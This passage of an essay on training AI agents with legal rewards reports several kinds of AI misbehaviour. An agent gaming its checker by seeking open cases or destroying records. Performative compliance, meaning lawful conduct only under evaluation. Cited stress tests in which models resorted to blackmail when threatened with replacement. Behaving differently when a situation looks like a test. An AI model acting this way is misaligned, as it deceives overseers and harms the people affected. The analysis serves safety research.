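| Expert consensus | Joint inspection, 12 June | 26 June | On time |

All four deadlines differ, but a yes-or-no label hides some of the disagreement. The text and the purpose lead to the same answer for 24 June but would lead to different answers for a repayment on 18 June. Among the legal rewards described earlier, those built from court records use what courts decided, while those based on comparisons checked by law students are closer to expert consensus.

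*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article that proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, considers two ways for an agent to judge legality. The agent could interpret the legal sources itself, but it might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could destabilise the legal order. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority. But some rules that bind governments almost never come before a court, so there is little to predict.

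Court predictions also create an incentive to hide evidence. Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about the material consequences. Suppose a court that saw all the evidence would certainly condemn a plan, but there is only a 2% chance that the case reaches such a court. An agent that minimises the predicted chance of losing in court would treat the plan as 98% safe, and could lower the predicted risk further by destroying records. The article therefore suggests that predictions should exclude bribery, perjury, hidden evidence and pardons. It compares this to the way a US federal court estimates how a state's highest court would rule, where the federal court can't base its estimate on a judge's willingness to take bribes. The gold reward would then be the ruling of an honest court that knows all the facts, and no dataset records such rulings directly.

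O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that judicial opinions often leave out part of the reasoning that produced them. Even when rulings are honest, a reward model trained on opinions may therefore learn how judges present their decisions better than how they reach them.

### Questions with no settled answer

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that existing law gives no settled answer in some cases, whatever method a judge uses, so the judge has to make a choice. General rules use ordinary words, which have clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature Hart called "open texture". In his best-known example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Dworkin disagreed, and held that even hard cases almost always have a right answer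 that judges can find by reasoning from principles. Kolt and colleagues deliberately leave this dispute open.

If Hart is right, an electric scooter in the park has no true label until a court supplies one, but a reward model still outputs a score for it. If Dworkin is right, the scooter has a true label, but good lawyers may disagree about it indefinitely. Either way, disagreement among lawyers limits test accuracy. Suppose 20% of the cases in a dataset are open and lawyers split evenly on them. Even a perfect reward model would match a randomly chosen lawyer on all of the clear cases but only half of the open ones, for an accuracy of 90%. A developer who doesn't know how many cases are open can't tell from that figure whether the model is perfect or makes mistakes on clear cases.

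An agent that looks for profitable conduct its checker will approve has a reason to seek out open cases. They could then make up more than 20% of the cases it handles, which would make them matter more.

### Selection at the boundary

Suppose an agent that manages rented flats draws up 1,000 plans for raising income, 900 lawful and 100 unlawful. A checker approves 95% of the lawful plans (855) and 5% of the unlawful ones (5), so 0.6% of the 860 approved plans are unlawful. A lawyer who read the approved plans in random order would read about 140, on average, before finding an unlawful one.

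But the agent carries out the ten most profitable plans rather than choosing at random. If the five unlawful plans are the most profitable, it picks all five, and half of the plans it carries out are unlawful, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

Unlawful plans are often profitable, since many laws exist to stop people from profiting at others' expense. The problem can appear even if some unlawful plans earn less than some lawful ones. The table assumes that profits follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of plan, and varies how much more the unlawful ones earn on average.

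| Extra profit of unlawful plans (standard deviations) | Unlawful plans among the ten chosen, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.7 |

Even with an advantage of one standard deviation, the unlawful share of the agent's conduct is about eight times the share among approved plans.

The number of plans matters too. If the agent draws up 10,000 plans in the same proportions, 50 unlawful ones pass the check. If those pay best, all ten chosen plans are unlawful. An agent that draws up more plans therefore needs a more accurate checker, just as a larger n in best-of-n sampling exposes more of a reward model's errors.

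Choosing between interpretations has the same effect. If an agent may follow any defensible reading of the deposit statute, it will hold the money until 14 July. Where the text favours landlords more than the case law does, it will follow the text. Each choice has some legal support, but together they always favour the landlord, which no single method of interpretation would do.

### When the law moves and the reward model doesn't

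The boundary example assumes that the law stays the same. If the law changes, a frozen reward model keeps scoring answers against the old law. Its error grows as legislatures amend statutes and courts overrule cases, even if nobody trains the policy any further. Suppose a reward model gives the right verdict on 95% of yes-or-no questions when its training ends, and changes in the law then reverse the answers to 3% of the original questions each year, never the same question twice. Its accuracy falls to about 92% after one year and 81.5% after five.

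This error is separate from overoptimisation. Let $S$ be the proxy reward, $G_0$ the gold reward under the law at the time of training, and $G_t$ the gold reward under the law now. Then

$$S - G_t = (S - G_0) + (G_0 - G_t)$$

The first bracketed term is the reward model's original error, which optimisation exploits as the policy changes, even if the law stays the same. The second is legal drift, which can occur over time without any change in the policy and would exist even if the reward model had been perfect.

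Overoptimisation and a change in the law can make each other's effects much worse. Suppose a policy drafts tenancy contracts, and the reward model scores a contract with a cleaning fee 1 point higher than one without. Cleaning fees are lawful at the time of training. The reward model also gives the extra point to contracts that disguise a forbidden fee under another name, which is an ordinary reward model error. The reference policy writes 89% of its contracts without a fee, 10% with a cleaning fee and 1% with a disguised fee. The developer optimises the policy with a KL penalty of strength 0.25, and the legislature later bans cleaning fees. The table shows the share of unlawful contracts.

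| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 11% |
| Optimised policy | 8% | 87% |

Optimisation alone adds 7 percentage points and the ban alone adds 10, but together they add 86. The optimised policy had moved towards the clause that the legislature later banned. This could plausibly happen in practice, because legislatures often act when a profitable practice becomes common. The optimised policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only 1.6 nats.

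A developer can measure the effect of legal change separately from overoptimisation. Lawyers can mark a fixed set of old responses under the law at the time of training and again under current law. Because the responses are the same, any fall in the marks comes from legal change. To measure overoptimisation, the lawyers can mark responses from both the reference policy and the optimised policy under the old law.

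The starting point for retraining also matters. Suppose the developer corrects the reward model after the ban, so that it scores a contract with either kind of fee 1 point below a contract without one. Retraining from the original reference policy with the same penalty reduces the share of unlawful contracts to 0.2%. Retraining from the optimised policy reduces it only to 11%, because the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to its previous behaviour.

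### How models handle amended and overruled law

Current law may not always be the right standard either, because courts generally apply the statute that was in force when the relevant events happened. For example, a court in 2023 might have to apply the law of 2016 to a guarantee given in 2016. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify the applicable statute. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after the country's new Civil Code had replaced several older statutes. Half of the judgments relied on the old statutes and half on the Code.

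Each model read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then chose which provisions applied and which version of each. The score is the number of correct choices divided by the number of provisions that either the model or the court selected. If the court cited three provisions and the model chose two of those plus an irrelevant one, the score is 2 out of 4.

On samples from the dataset, all nine models scored above 70% when the Code applied and below 25% when older law did. In 69–94% of their errors, the models applied the Code to a case governed by the old law. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, since the models identified a provision's version 88–100% of the time when shown it by itself and answered more than 80% of questions about the transition rules correctly.

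The table shows scores on old-law cases with and without a brief hint about the rules on timing. The ranges cover different settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

| Model | No hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2–24% | 9–47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13–15% | 47–50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1–3% | 10–13% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 29% | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 2% | 35% |

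Most of the models improved a lot with the hint, so much of the failure came from not considering timing. But even with the hint, the best scores were around 50%. The highest score without a hint came from one of the smaller models with its reasoning switched off, so general ability did not predict performance on this task well. The study covers only one country and one reform, and its labels come from the provisions that courts cited, so any mistakes in those citations would carry over into the labels.

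These errors are the opposite of a frozen reward model's drift, because the models had learned the new law and applied it too widely. A reward model retrained on the latest statutes could do the same, and penalise a policy for correctly applying the 2016 law to the 2016 guarantee. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in Korean law, cites a study called LawShift, which found that language models also often fail to adjust their judgments when a legislature revises a statute. The paper points out that most legal benchmarks assume a fixed governing rule, so they can't detect either mistake.

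Overruled cases are hard for a different reason, because the change may lie deep inside a long opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. They gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion (median length 17,607 words) and asked which case or cases it had overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named all of them correctly 73% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy was 82% for decisions since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882. Newer models may do much better, but the result still matters for legal reward models, because a developer who uses a language model to find out-of-date labels relies on the same skill.

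### When conduct shapes the standard

Legal standards also change in response to the conduct they regulate. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so companies adopted visible structures such as written policies and complaint procedures. Courts came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. Edelman called such measures symbolic compliance, and described the law as "endogenous" because the organisations it governed helped define what it required.

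A gold reward based on a legal standard isn't fixed if that standard can change. Suppose a letting company's AI agent sends every tenant a polite deposit review form and then delays payment for months. At first, a gold reward based on court rulings would be low. If courts began to accept the form as evidence of fair treatment, the gold reward would rise although the agent's conduct hadn't changed. The proxy and gold rewards would then converge, and a developer might conclude that overoptimisation had stopped, even though the tenants were still waiting for their money.

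The standard of reasonable care could move in the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss research that found jurors judging negligence give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness. Language models show the same tendency. If thousands of agents trained on similar rewards skip the same precaution, skipping it becomes normal, and both jurors and model judges may come to see it as reasonable.

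An agent can also influence which disputes produce a ruling. Suppose a company faces 100 lawsuits over the same clause and would win 60 of them. Its agent settles the 40 weak cases privately and takes the rest to court. The published record shows 60 wins and no losses. Every ruling may be correct, but a reward model trained on published decisions would learn that the clause is always valid.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to be subject to the law in practice, to use contracts and courts to pursue their goals, and to help write, interpret and enforce legal rules. Humans and agents might then reshape the law together, which Kolt calls "legal coevolution". Kolt and colleagues compare the risk to Edelman's findings and to regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulator. Among other responses, they suggest limiting the role of AI in lawmaking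 and keeping consequential legal decisions with people. This would protect legislation and judgments better than it would protect customary standards, which change without a formal decision.

### The case for and against law as a target

Despite these problems, the law has advantages over the alternatives. *Law-Following AI* argues that in a republic the law has more public legitimacy than any other single source of values, including values chosen by AI companies, which employ a very narrow slice of humanity. Lawyers also largely agree on which sources count, such as constitutions, statutes and case law, and courts can settle disputes about what those sources mean. Ethics has no equivalent institution. The article proposes that agents serve their users within the limits of the law, which would constrain the agents' goals without replacing them.

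Kolt and colleagues add that the law is far more detailed than a company's list of principles, because courts have tested it in real disputes, and that its content updates "automatically" through legislatures and courts. A trained policy and its reward model don't change when the law does, and Kolt and colleagues accept that developers would have to update both training resources and test suites regularly. A developer's own list of values would change less often and so cause less drift, but only because no public process could change it.

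Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, supports giving AI agents legal duties but doubts that law is an easier target for training. An agent optimised for the letter of the law may find the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't forbid. Following the spirit of the law means working out what a rule is for, which requires the moral and social judgement that the framework was meant to avoid. The objection is strong but probably overstates how much room legal disputes leave for disagreement. In the deposit example, the four methods give deadlines up to a month apart, but all of them require the landlord to repay. Disagreement about fairness in general could be much wider.

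Hernandez Delgado's other main concern is "performative compliance", where an agent behaves lawfully during evaluation and differently once oversight weakens. The paper cites Anthropic's stress tests of 16 models in simulated companies. All the major models tested sometimes engaged in harmful conduct such as blackmail when they faced a goal conflict or the threat of replacement, and explicit prohibitions only partly prevented it. In a separate study of 25 models, five behaved measurably differently depending on whether the situation looked like a test or real use.

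These experiments show that an instruction not to do something can fail. They don't show that law is a worse target than others, because the same failure would affect an agent trained on a company's values, as Hernandez Delgado acknowledges. They are also simulations, and none involved training a model on a legal reward. The paper also reports some encouraging evidence from a test in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of international humanitarian law. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them. But those requests were blatant, and refusing a request is easier than noticing a violation in the middle of a long task.

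Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that developers who try to improve scores on legal benchmarks might inadvertently train systems to break the law in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend adding tests in which adversarial experts look for violations that the benchmarks don't cover. They also note that human lawyers exploit loopholes all the time. This is limited reassurance, because a loophole that one lawyer finds helps one client, while an agent could use it in every contract it drafts until somebody notices.

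Full compliance could also be the wrong goal. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that legislators may never have intended some rules to apply strictly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that refuses to break the speed limit in a medical emergency. They regard law as a minimum standard for acceptable behaviour, and they reject compliance with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Any exception again requires someone to make a choice about values.

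### Dates, sources and referrals

Dating every label is a low-effort remedy for drift. Each comparison would record the jurisdiction, the date of the events, the version of the statute and the date of the judgement. When a statute changes, the developer can then find the labels that depend on it. If a reform affects 3% of 20,000 comparisons and a lawyer needs ten minutes for each, relabelling those takes 100 hours, while relabelling the whole dataset would take more than 3,300. The old labels should stay in the dataset with their dates, because the old law still governs older events. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that dates alone won't be enough, since their models had the facts of each case and still chose the wrong version. Dates are also less useful when a court changes a general principle, because the change can affect labels that don't mention any statute.

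Another option is to let the policy and the reward model look up current law instead of relying on their training. *Law-Following AI* expects agents to search statutes and case law as they change, and Kolt and colleagues want the databases of local rules mentioned earlier to be updated regularly. This would make new law available on the day it takes effect, without retraining. But neither work tests the idea, and existing evidence suggests that access to the text is not enough. Zhang and colleagues gave their models the overruling opinion itself, and the best one still failed to identify the overruled cases more than a quarter of the time.

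A model can also decline to answer when the law is unclear. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking models whether one case had overruled another. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true".

| Model | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 |

Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. GPT-5 scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro if $c$ is below about 1.6, and lower if $c$ is above that. In legal advice, a confident mistake can harm a client far more than a referral to a lawyer, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more cautious model, may be preferable even though it gives far fewer right answers.

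The same scoring rule could serve as a training reward. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a positive expected reward only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the policy should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. If $c$ is too high, the policy learns to decline almost everything, including questions with settled answers. For Hart's open cases, "unknown" may be the only accurate label, but the training data would have to include "unknown" as a possible answer. A policy can't learn to decline from comparisons that force a choice between two confident answers.

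Referring plans to a person works best after the agent has chosen among them. In the boundary example, a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each plan would need 143 hours to review all 860 approved plans, but only 100 minutes to review the ten the agent chose. If the lawyer catches four of the five unlawful plans among those ten and the agent replaces them with the next most profitable ones, the number of unlawful plans falls from five to one.

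Legal review is harder to justify for an agent that takes thousands of small actions a day, and *Law-Following AI* warns that consulting a lawyer on every legal question would make agents much less efficient. A hurried lawyer may also miss the plans that are hardest to classify. The developer has to control which plans go to the lawyer. If the agent decides and its reward is income, training will favour agents that refer few profitable plans, so referral needs a fixed trigger that the agent can't alter, such as a plan's expected profit.
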